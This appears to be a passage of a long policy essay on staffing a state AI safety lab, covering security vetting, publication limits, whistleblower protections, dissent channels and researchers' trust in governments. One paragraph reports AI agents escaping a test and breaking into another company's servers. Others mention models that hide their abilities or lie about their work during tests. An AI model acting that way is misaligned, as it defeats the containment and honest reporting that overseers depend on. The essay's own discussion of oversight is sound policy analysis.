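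A difference in willingness to be vetted could matter more. If 60% of both groups are citizens but safety researchers are half as likely to accept vetting, their share falls from 9% to 5%. There is no evidence that they are either more or less willing. Some already test whether models can help people build weapons and may expect government scrutiny, while others may have chosen safety research partly because they wanted to work openly.

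The rules probably affect some kinds of safety research more than others. Just Security points out that testing whether a model can help with biological, nuclear or cyber weapons might release controlled information to the person running the test. The rules on military technology start from a presumption of refusal for Chinese nationals, so a lab might have to keep them away from such tests altogether. Research on deception in small public models doesn't raise this problem. A state lab could therefore recruit widely for some alignment research while drawing its weapons testers from a much smaller group.

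The private labs already have some of the data that would settle these questions, because American employers must record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with temporary permission to work. The labs could publish totals for their safety and capability teams. Agencies could report how many candidates for each kind of job withdraw during vetting and how many fail. To find out how many people a clearance requirement deters from applying, an agency could advertise similar posts with and without one, much as the Zambian experiment varied its recruitment posters.

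### Why vet researchers at all

The strongest reason for vetting is that one employee could give away the whole model. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, fit in files that anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy. AI Frontiers describes state spying organisations with more than 1,000 people, who could attack a lab's computers while recruiting its staff at every level. The private labs take this seriously. Anthropic says in its share filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there, and warns that foreign states could pressure employees after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

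Safety researchers have their own reasons to want model weights protected from theft. Someone who steals the weights can remove safeguards that the researchers spent months building. Many safety researchers also work with unreleased models before all the safeguards are in place, so a spy on a testing team could do a lot of damage.

A clearance offers limited protection. Edward Snowden had one when he copied the National Security Agency's files. The agency responded by monitoring its staff more closely and requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive actions. These controls work against disloyal citizens as well as disloyal foreigners, and they exclude nobody in advance. They may well protect model weights better than a citizenship rule, though a lab facing a determined foreign government would want background checks too.

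Vetting is also becoming more common at private labs, which narrows the difference between them and a state lab. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help vetting personnel.

A week later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department went further and required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. If such restrictions became permanent, foreign safety researchers would have less reason to stay at American private labs but would still be ineligible for most work at the state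 lab, so many would probably leave the country.

### Ways to lose fewer people

Most of the proposed remedies aim to make the clearance process less of a deterrent to researchers. Wider use of interim clearances would shorten the wait. The June memorandum also orders officials to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government, and LawAI proposes clearing its members while they remain in their ordinary jobs. This would suit researchers who are willing to help but can't put their careers on hold for eight months.

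LawAI also suggests that agency heads waive the rules on recent drug use for people with essential skills. In the example above, waivers could add only one researcher directly, because vetting rejects only one. They might add more by encouraging people to apply who now assume they would fail vetting.

A lab could gain far more by not requiring clearances for some posts. If the 12 willing non-citizens and the six citizens who disliked the vetting all took these posts, the state lab would get 29 researchers instead of 11. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI labs does not require direct access to the full model's weights. Just Security proposes a graduated system, with simple checks for most employees, a closer look at the foreign contacts of those who test unreleased models, and the strictest vetting for the few who could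 move the weights or disable safeguards.

This would be harder in safety research than in most other work. Safety researchers need to study the strongest model, because it may behave differently from weaker ones, and those who examine its inner workings need some access to its weights. If the government classified the model, uncleared staff would have to work on older or smaller ones. A researcher who joined to make the most dangerous system safer might see little point in that. The lab could instead let uncleared staff run experiments on the strongest model through a monitored system that prevents copying, as long as the government did not classify the results.

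Researchers from allied countries could also join on the basis of their own governments' vetting. American rules on military technology already accept a foreign government's clearance for some transfers. The Manhattan Project also relied on Britain's assurances about the scientists it sent, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. This arrangement would not help Chinese citizens, who are probably one of the largest groups of foreign researchers in American labs.

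British vetting depends more on residence. Security Check, the level needed for regular access to secret material, normally requires about five years in the country, and Developed Vetting, for top secret material, about ten. Applicants for Developed Vetting face a long interview about their private lives but no polygraph. Some posts are open only to British citizens, but the civil service also accepts Commonwealth citizens who have the right to work in Britain. An Indian researcher who has lived in London for six years could therefore qualify for secret work there, but could not get an American clearance after six years in San Francisco. The residence rules cause more trouble for recent arrivals, including any American safety researcher who moves to London to join a state lab.

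## Secrecy, publication and the freedom to speak out

Researchers who get a security clearance must keep secret most of what they learn through it. Scientists often accept lower pay for the right to publish, so a state lab that denies them this right may have to pay more to hire them, and some may refuse at any salary.

### What scientists give up to publish

It is hard to measure how much scientists value publishing, because the firms that allow it may also hire better people. Suppose an open firm pays its scientists $120,000, while a secretive firm pays its own $110,000 but would have paid the open firm's scientists $150,000. Each scientist at the open firm has given up $30,000 to publish, even though they earn more than the scientists at the secretive firm.

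The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in 2004 by studying young biologists who had several job offers at once. Ability could not explain the differences between offers made to the same person. Jobs that gave scientists some freedom to choose their own research, or encouraged them to publish it, paid substantially less. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, put the difference at roughly 20–30% of salary. The difference remained when Stern left out university jobs, but it appeared only when he compared offers to the same person.

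If AI safety researchers felt the same way, the San Francisco alignment researcher with a salary of $425,000 would want $85,000 to $128,000 more a year to work in secret. That is only about a tenth of the $983,000 in salary and shares that the researcher would lose by moving to the top of the federal pay scales.

Some people, though, would want much more money to accept secrecy. Aghion and colleagues point out that Stern's method covers only scientists who would consider both kinds of job. If some scientists would join a secretive firm for 25% more pay and others would not join for any salary, the observed pay difference would be 25%, even though no raise would attract the second group.

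Surveys have found that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) asked more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering what they wanted from a career. Those who preferred industry cared less about independence, publishing and recognition from other scientists, and more about salary and access to resources. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed over 1,900 doctoral candidates who were about to look for work. Among those most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would give up publishing without extra pay. Others in the survey would refuse to give it up at almost any salary.

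A secretive lab could therefore avoid paying extra by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, but those people may not be the best researchers. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in whether they could publish. More capable scientists wanted more money to give up publishing because they cared more about it. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* found that industrial scientists motivated by intellectual challenge, independence and contributing to society also produce more novel patents.

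A researcher's reason for publishing also affects whether higher pay can make up for secrecy. Someone who wants papers mainly to get a better job later could accept a higher salary instead. Money is a poor substitute for publishing if the researcher wants other labs to use a new safety test, or wants outsiders to know what a model can do. None of these surveys covered AI safety researchers, but wanting to publish for such reasons is probably common among people who chose the field because they were worried about AI.

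### What it costs to direct a researcher

Besides imposing secrecy, a lab can take away scientists' freedom to choose what to work on, which Aghion and colleagues model. They assume that a scientist could earn R in another profession. After seeing a problem, the scientist prefers either the practical approach, which might lead to a product, or an alternative that is more interesting but does nothing for the project. The probability of preferring the practical approach is α. Having to follow the less attractive approach is as unpleasant as losing z in pay.

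A university lets scientists choose, so it can hire them for R. A firm always makes them take the practical approach, so they ask for

R + (1 − α)z

If R is $250,000, z is $200,000 and the scientist would choose the practical approach three times out of four anyway, the firm has to pay $300,000, of which $50,000 is for control over the choice of approach.

Control is worth this price only if success is valuable enough. Let p be the chance that the practical approach works and V the value of success. Directing the scientist raises the chance of success from αp to p, which is worth (1 − α)pV, and adds (1 − α)z to the wage. The employer therefore gains from control if pV exceeds z. In this example, if the practical approach has a one in ten chance of working, success must be worth more than $2 million for the employer to gain.

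Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug worth $10 billion that takes ten stages to develop. At the last stage, wages hardly matter compared with getting everyone to work on the drug. At the first stage, the chance that all the later stages succeed may be only one in a thousand, so success there is worth about $10 million. Lower-paid scientists who sometimes follow their own interests can then be the better choice.

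A state lab could apply the same reasoning to safety work. In the last weeks before it uses a new model, it has good reason to tell researchers exactly what to test. But nobody yet knows which ideas for detecting deception in much stronger models will work, so the lab may get better results for the same money by letting researchers in that area choose their own projects.

Researchers will accept less pay for this freedom only if they expect to keep it. In the model, universities can credibly promise it because their administrators gain little from interfering. A firm's owner can't, because buying equipment that suits only one line of work is always a way to restrict what researchers do. A government that regards its lab as vital to national security has strong reasons to interfere, so in this respect a state lab might have to pay as much as a firm, even though it has no shareholders.

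Control over research problems and secrecy don't always go together. A classified lab could let its researchers choose their problems but forbid them to publish, while a company could assign problems and encourage papers about them. Stern's estimate covers jobs that offered either freedom, so it does not show how much a lab that took away both would have to pay.

### Safety research in secret

The most obvious drawback of classified work for researchers is that it limits the reputation they can build. Someone who spends five years on secret tests may have nothing to show the next employer except a job title and a few references from people who can't say much. This weakens the researcher's outside option, so the state lab could pay less to keep them. Applicants who foresee this will ask for higher starting pay.

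The restrictions also continue after people leave. Those who have worked with the most sensitive intelligence must, for the rest of their lives, let the government review related writing before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without this review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings, though the government had not argued in the case that the book revealed classified information.

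Secrecy can also make the research worse because fewer people can check it. Outsiders may find a flaw in a published test for deception, but only cleared colleagues can examine a classified one, and some of them may depend on the test for their own results. Private labs also can't use a classified test to make their models safer. This would particularly bother researchers who want AI to be safer, regardless of who makes it so.

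In return, a state lab could give its researchers intelligence that a company cannot, such as who is trying to steal models and how foreign groups misuse them. A tester may also need classified facts about bomb design to judge whether a model's advice about nuclear weapons is accurate. Someone who studies misuse might therefore learn more at the state lab than anywhere else. Private labs already let some of their safety staff work on unreleased models, so a researcher who studies deception would gain much less from moving unless the state had stronger models.

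The state lab could keep weapons tests secret and still let its alignment researchers publish their methods. But the American institute was reportedly ordered to stop publishing, which gives applicants a reason to doubt that such a policy would last.

### How open the private labs are

Private labs also give researchers less freedom than universities do. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training data, partly because of competition. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Safety researchers at these companies still publish a great deal, but their employers decide what they may publish.

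Confidentiality agreements also limit what staff can say. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation and complained that broad agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this demand in May 2024, after the terms became public.

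Companies can restrict outside reviewers too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave information to two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. A September letter to the company from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the operation.

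Even so, METR was able to publish a detailed report on the incident in late August. A state lab could have kept the whole incident secret and required METR's staff to have clearances before investigating it. Private labs are less open than universities, but a safety researcher who moved from a private lab to a classified one would probably still lose a lot of freedom.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

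On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their concern that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

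*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes some explanation from both sides. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

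OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both may be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while doing what they thought their jobs required.

Either way, the case could make other safety researchers more interested in leaving OpenAI, but it gives them little reason to join a state lab. The three researchers were able to post their letter online, describe their work in general terms and look for jobs at rival companies. If they had shared classified information with METR, they could have faced prosecution, and they might not have been able to tell the public what the dispute was about. A classified lab does mark its secret documents, though,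 so its staff may find it easier to tell what they must not share.

### What a worried employee may lawfully do

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, protects employees at private labs whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. If one of them finds that a model hides its abilities during tests, and managers plan to use it anyway, the employee can report this to managers with authority to deal with the problem, to the state's attorney general or to a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

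SB 53 covers reports of violations of the law and of "specific and substantial" dangers from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could seriously harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A researcher needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The law may not cover capability researchers who notice the same problem, because assessing risk is not their job.

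Federal law adds some protection. Anyone may confidentially give trade secrets to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Employees of publicly traded companies, which now include Anthropic, can report securities fraud to regulators or Congress. These laws are less useful when a company is doing something dangerous but legal, and none gives researchers a general right to take company secrets to a newspaper.

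In a government lab, a researcher's rights depend on who employs them. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civil servants who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They can take evidence, even if it is classified, to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, and they can take unclassified evidence to the press unless a statute forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some flights. A civil servant with an unclassified concern may therefore be freer to talk to a reporter than a researcher at a private lab.

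A separate law covers contractors' employees. It protects reports to Congress, inspectors general and certain managers, but not to the press. Intelligence agencies have their own rules. The table summarizes the position in each setting.

| Employer | Managers | Regulator or inspector general | Congress | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab in California | Protected for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Protected on the same terms | Clearly protected only for fraud at a listed company | Generally not protected |
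| Civil-service lab | Protected | Protected, even for classified evidence | Protected for unclassified evidence and some classified evidence | Protected only for unclassified evidence that no statute keeps secret |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | Protected if the manager is responsible for dealing with misconduct | Protected | Protected, but with no extra right to reveal classified evidence | Not protected |
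| Lab inside an intelligence agency | Protected | Protected | Protected for reports to the intelligence committees | A crime if the evidence is classified |

These protections may be weaker in practice. A state lab could suspend a researcher's clearance, which would end their work there at once. The law forbids agencies to do this as retaliation, but courts generally refuse to review whether someone deserves a clearance, so the researcher must appeal mostly within the executive branch. Inspectors general also depend on the president for their jobs, and he dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. If the president wanted the state lab to move quickly, a researcher might reasonably doubt that an inspector general would hold it back.

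### What happens to people who leak

A private-sector employee who gives company secrets to a reporter can expect to lose the job and any unvested shares, and the company may sue for damages. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. But prosecutors must normally show that the person meant to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit, which is difficult when the person was trying to warn the public.

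The Espionage Act also allows up to ten years in prison for each count of giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone profited. Courts have not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, was sentenced in 2018 to five years and three months for sending one classified report on Russian election hacking to a news site.

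In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 punishes unauthorised disclosure with up to two years in prison, again with no public-interest defence. British whistleblower law does not protect a disclosure that is a crime. The likely sentence is shorter than in the United States, but a researcher at a British state lab would have no safer way to take secret evidence to the press.

A researcher who leaves a private lab for classified work therefore risks prison, rather than just their career, if they leak information as a last resort. Most researchers will never want to leak anything, but those who join a lab because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe are more likely than most to imagine needing to. The risk of prison may therefore deter them from classified work more than it deters other staff.

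### A formal way to disagree

Staff who can't warn the public need a way to make the lab listen. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a formal dissent channel for a US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Several agencies already have such channels. Some only make sure that leaders hear a complaint, whereas the proposed channel would have to try to settle the dispute.

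The model is a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where an employee might report a possible safety failure at a power plant. A three-person panel reviews the case. Ideally, its members know the technical subject and don't manage the employee who raised it. In the AI project, the panel could come from an internal audit team. A representative could argue the case to keep the researcher anonymous, and the researcher could appeal the decision.

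This would suit a technical dispute, such as whether a test shows that a model is safe. Cleared colleagues could examine all the evidence, unlike a reporter or a member of the public. It would also offer more than SB 53 requires of private labs, which must provide an anonymous channel but need not let an independent panel decide.

Anonymity would be harder to guarantee. If only four people study deception in the lab's newest model, their manager can probably guess which of them complained. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing dissent channels, and that retaliation has sometimes happened even though most agencies forbid it. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, has called legal protection for using these channels "untested".

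Contractors would face a further problem, because the law protects them only if the danger is "substantial and specific". A researcher may have good evidence that a model is deceptive but be unable to say what harm it will do or when. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress explicitly cover dissent channels and protect people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The second change would help in private labs too, since SB 53 also requires a specific danger.

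A panel may also take too long, since the lab could finish training a model and start using it before three reviewers had read the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore also proposes letting any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately. That person would have to justify the decision within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Because somebody could misuse this power to sabotage the project, an alternative would let staff only request a pause, and the audit or risk team would have to consider the request quickly.

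The channel would be less useful to researchers who object to the project's purpose. Three technical experts can decide whether a test is sound, but they have no authority to decide whether the country should be racing to build the model. A researcher who lost that argument could resign but might not be allowed to explain why in public. The panel's independence would also be in doubt if project leaders could replace the auditors on it.

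To attract safety researchers, the government would have to convince them that the channel would work even when a complaint was inconvenient. Congress could establish the channel in law and give the panel's members fixed terms, so that project leaders could not abolish the channel or remove panel members during a dispute. The lab could also publish the number of complaints each year, how long they took to resolve and how many changed a decision. These figures would show applicants whether complaining had made a difference, while revealing few technical secrets.

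## Whether safety researchers share a government's aims

Researchers who can accept a state lab's pay, vetting and secrecy still have to decide whether they want the lab to succeed. In the matching model, θ is the value a worker places on the employer's success, and for a state lab it depends on the government's aims.

### Safety, military advantage and prestige

A government could build a frontier lab to protect the public from dangerous AI, to gain a military advantage, or to show that the country can compete with the best companies. Most governments would have all three aims to some degree, and researchers would find out which mattered most only when the aims conflicted.

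Suppose a tester finds that a new model lies about its work in one task out of 200, and that fixing the fault will take four months. Managers at a lab meant to protect the public would probably wait. Managers worried about a foreign military would weigh the fault against what the rival might achieve in that time, and might use the model anyway with extra monitoring. If the prime minister had already announced a launch date, the lab might keep to it despite the fault, since no outsider could see it. The tester's work therefore protects fewer people in some of these labs than in others.

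Some safety researchers think the worst outcome would be for a dictatorship to build the most powerful AI first, and they could have a higher θ at a military lab than at a civilian one. Others would help a government test models but not make weapons. Alignment researchers would find it hard to limit their help in this way, because a model that reliably does what its operators intend is more useful for almost any purpose, including war, so they have to trust whoever will use it.

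### How far AI workers trusted governments

Between 2019 and 2021, three surveys asked AI workers about governments and military work. They are now dated, since they came before ChatGPT and the American government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. None reports separately what safety researchers thought about working for a government.

In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They asked how much each person trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Respondents working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public in a 2018 survey. Respondents trusted the government of the country where they worked more than its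 military, though they still did not trust that government very much. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and the most trust in scientific associations and international research organisations. A lab run jointly by several governments, like the European physics laboratory CERN, might have appealed to these researchers more than one run by a defence ministry.

Company staff had similar views. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page 2020), a CSET report, describes a spring 2020 survey that was emailed to about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies and received 160 responses. Of those who answered the question on trust, more than three-quarters trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest, while only a minority trusted the US government or military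 that much. A state lab would have had to hire these people away from employers they trusted more.

Evidence from that time suggests that a government trying to overcome this distrust by pointing to a foreign threat would have persuaded mainly people who were already willing. Among respondents who felt positive about work funded by the Defense Department, 40% told Aiken and colleagues that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers rated managing the risks of competition with China as less important than the public did, at 1.77 out of 3 against 2.52. They warn that their wording may explain part of this gap, since someone can take the risk seriously and still doubt that companies and governments can manage it.

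### Weapons and weather forecasts

Despite distrust of the military, most AI workers in the CSET survey did not object to its funding. When asked about working on a project funded by the Defense Department, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The project's purpose made a large difference. Aiken and colleagues showed each respondent one of five hypothetical contracts that their employer might bid for. 86% were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, compared with 42% for making American soldiers more effective with augmented-reality headsets. These groups had only 21 and 19 people, respectively, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

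The conference researchers drew similar distinctions. Zhang and colleagues found that 58% of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons strongly opposed other researchers working on them, compared with 20% of those asked about surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% of those asked about military logistics.

RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. According to a CSET comparison of this survey with another, 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, though most were comfortable with many other military uses. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that nearly 90% thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. CSET points out that RAND asked what people were comfortable with, not what they would work on.

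Aiken and colleagues also asked what put people off Defense Department work. Respondents who felt negative about it overwhelmingly chose discomfort with how the department would use the work. Only one of these 17 respondents (6%) chose security clearances. People who felt positive were more likely to be put off by clearances and poorly resourced projects. If safety researchers are similar, faster vetting will help a state lab hire people who already accept its aims but will do almost nothing to recruit people who reject them.

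Some of the unwilling respondents might have changed their minds for a different kind of project. Across the whole sample, the most popular condition was that the work bring a global benefit such as humanitarian relief. A majority also said they would be more willing if the money paid only for basic research, and about 40% chose stronger commitments to safety. The Defense Department had adopted ethical principles for AI a month before the survey began, but two-thirds of respondents had never heard of them, and more than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness.

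These surveys are weak evidence about the people a state lab would want to hire today. The response rates were 17% for Zhang and colleagues, 4% for Aiken and colleagues and about 1% for RAND, and people with strong views may have been more or less likely to reply. When Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how familiar they were with AI safety, 15% chose "very familiar", the answer for people who had worked on the topic. They don't report whether this group trusted the military more or less than the others did. They do report that respondents who knew more about AI safety were more likely to want institutions to review research for possible harm before publishing it. Perhaps these respondents would also have accepted some secrecy more readily, but accepting review by other researchers is very different from accepting classification.

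### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 many AI researchers had to take a position on a military contract. Anthropic had signed a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department in July 2025. When they renegotiated it, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Talks collapsed at the end of February. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had previously applied only to foreign companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Within hours OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

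Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August, a federal judge in California found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

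Many staff at rival companies took Anthropic's side. An open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same two uses. By 27 February it had more than 330 signatures, including some from senior research scientists, according to Fortune (2026). When it had about 450, almost 400 were from Google employees, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By 10 March it had nearly 900. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for limits like Anthropic's. Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI then filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit.

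Anthropic's employees cheered the company's decision in online posts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They had reason to be pleased, because Anthropic had given up government contracts for its values. Employees who had suspected that the mission was public relations now had evidence that it was not.

The dispute may have made a state lab harder to staff by raising researchers' opinion of the private lab and lowering their opinion of the government. In the earlier example, a researcher with a θ of 0.2 at a private lab and 0.3 at the state lab needs a bonus of 0.4 to move. If the dispute swaps those two values, the researcher needs a bonus of 0.6. That is more than the 0.5 at which the state values success, so the state would no longer hire them.

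Others drew the opposite conclusion. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, supported the military's decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was bad for society when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. A researcher who agrees that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses AI might prefer to work for the government directly. People with this view had less reason to sign a letter, so although many researchers signed, the signatures don't show what share of the field objected.

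### Who resigned

Far fewer people left than signed. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% of the researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 contracts were not for building such weapons, so they were only a rough test of that promise. At least one person, Caitlin Kalinowski, had left OpenAI over its agreement by March. She had led its hardware and robotics work, and thought that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

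Google lost several people after it also signed a contract for classified work. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a director had left over the company's military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that she was protesting current military contracts rather than acting on speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

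The clearest example from safety research is Alex Turner, who worked on alignment at Google DeepMind. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes his long campaign inside the company against the Pentagon agreement. He lobbied Dean, tried to ensure Google would face consequences for signing, and proposed his own framework, which the company never evaluated. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and then the company quietly signed. Turner was open to some government work, arguing that Google could work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand from the Trump administration.

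Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left Google DeepMind in October and told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI. He also thought the company's governance was too weak for it to develop superintelligence safely. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"), a Chinese account of the BBC's report (Wang [王], 2026), the contract allows any lawful government purpose, and rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only where there is no appropriate human oversight. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, among others, have signed similar contracts.

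A few resignations can't show how most safety researchers feel, especially when leaving can cost someone millions of dollars in unvested shares. But Turner, Kirsch and Kalinowski said they objected to the terms on which the military could use AI and to the lack of oversight, so a state lab with firm limits on military use and proper oversight might have been acceptable to them. However, the American government has just spent most of a year fighting a company that asked for such limits. Staff at a private lab can also press their managers to refuse a contract. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Staff at a state lab would have no contract to oppose. They could ask ministers to accept limits, but those ministers would be part of the government that wants to use the AI.

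Project Maven also shows that a refusal may achieve little, since Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. A researcher who cares only about the outcome might therefore stay and try to influence how the military uses AI. In the CSET survey, respondents who felt positive about Defense Department projects often cited the chance to influence the department as a reason to work on them.

Most of the large American AI companies now work for the military, so a researcher who objects to this has fewer employers to choose from. This weakens one objection to a state lab, because leaving Google for one would no longer mean moving from civilian to military work. The change also makes Anthropic more attractive to anyone who cares about the two limits it defended.

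### When the government changes

Even if researchers share the aims of the government that hires them, they may not share those of the next one. Besley and Ghatak apply their model to a public agency whose mission changes when an election replaces the person or body that sets it. Staff who chose the agency for its old mission now value its success less, so they make less effort. Effort stays lower until the agency replaces them with people who share the new mission.

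How a researcher responds to a change of mission depends on their outside option. Suppose a state lab values success at 0.5 and its researchers have a θ of 0.3. A new government changes the mission, and θ falls to 0.1. One researcher has an outside option of 0.125, as before, while another has no good alternative and would accept almost any terms.

| Researcher | Before the election | After, with the old bonus | After, with a new bonus |
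|---|---|---|---|
| Good outside option | Bonus 0.2, effort 0.5 | Leaves | Bonus 0.4, effort 0.5 |
| Poor outside option | Bonus 0.1, effort 0.4 | Stays, effort 0.2 | Bonus 0.2, effort 0.3 |

If the lab does nothing, the researcher with good offers leaves and the other stays but does half as much. The lab can keep the first researcher by doubling the bonus, but its expected gain from that researcher then falls from 0.15 to 0.05. If a rule caps bonuses at 0.3, the lab can't keep that researcher. A change of mission is therefore worse for a lab than a general loss of morale, because the researchers other employers want leave first.

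Researchers who foresee a possible change in mission will ask for a larger bonus at the start. If the researcher with good offers expects an even chance that the mission will change soon after they join, and can't easily go back to a private lab, they will want a bonus of about 0.29 instead of 0.2. If they could return to their old job without losing anything, they would not ask for more, because they could leave when the mission changed. But people who move to government usually lose their unvested shares, and a private lab may not hold their place for four years.

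Besley and Ghatak suggest it may be efficient to let staff change with the government, so that each administration has people who share its aims. This could leave a safety lab short of staff, because experienced safety researchers are scarce and a replacement who needs a Top Secret clearance may wait about eight months to start. A lab whose testers all agreed with the president might also be slow to report that a project the president favoured was dangerous.

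The model also explains why staff may resist a new mission that seems beneficial. In the simple case where outside offers don't matter, the employer gains from a change only if it raises π + θ, the combined value of success to the employer and the worker. Suppose a new minister wants the lab to release models faster, which raises π from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the researchers' θ from 0.3 to 0.1. The total falls from 0.8 to 0.7, so the lab does worse even by the minister's own standards.

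### Officials under the other party's president

The best evidence on how much a change of government affects public employees' work comes from American procurement officers, who buy goods and services for federal agencies. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party of almost two million employees. The data exclude employees of the Defense Department and some other sensitive agencies.

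Presidents replace political appointees with members of their own party, but the party balance among career civil servants hardly changed when the other party won the presidency. Many officials therefore spent years working for a president from the other party. This let Spenkuch and colleagues compare the same officer's contracts under presidents of both parties, which controlled for lasting differences between officers, such as ability. They also controlled for changes over time that affected every officer.

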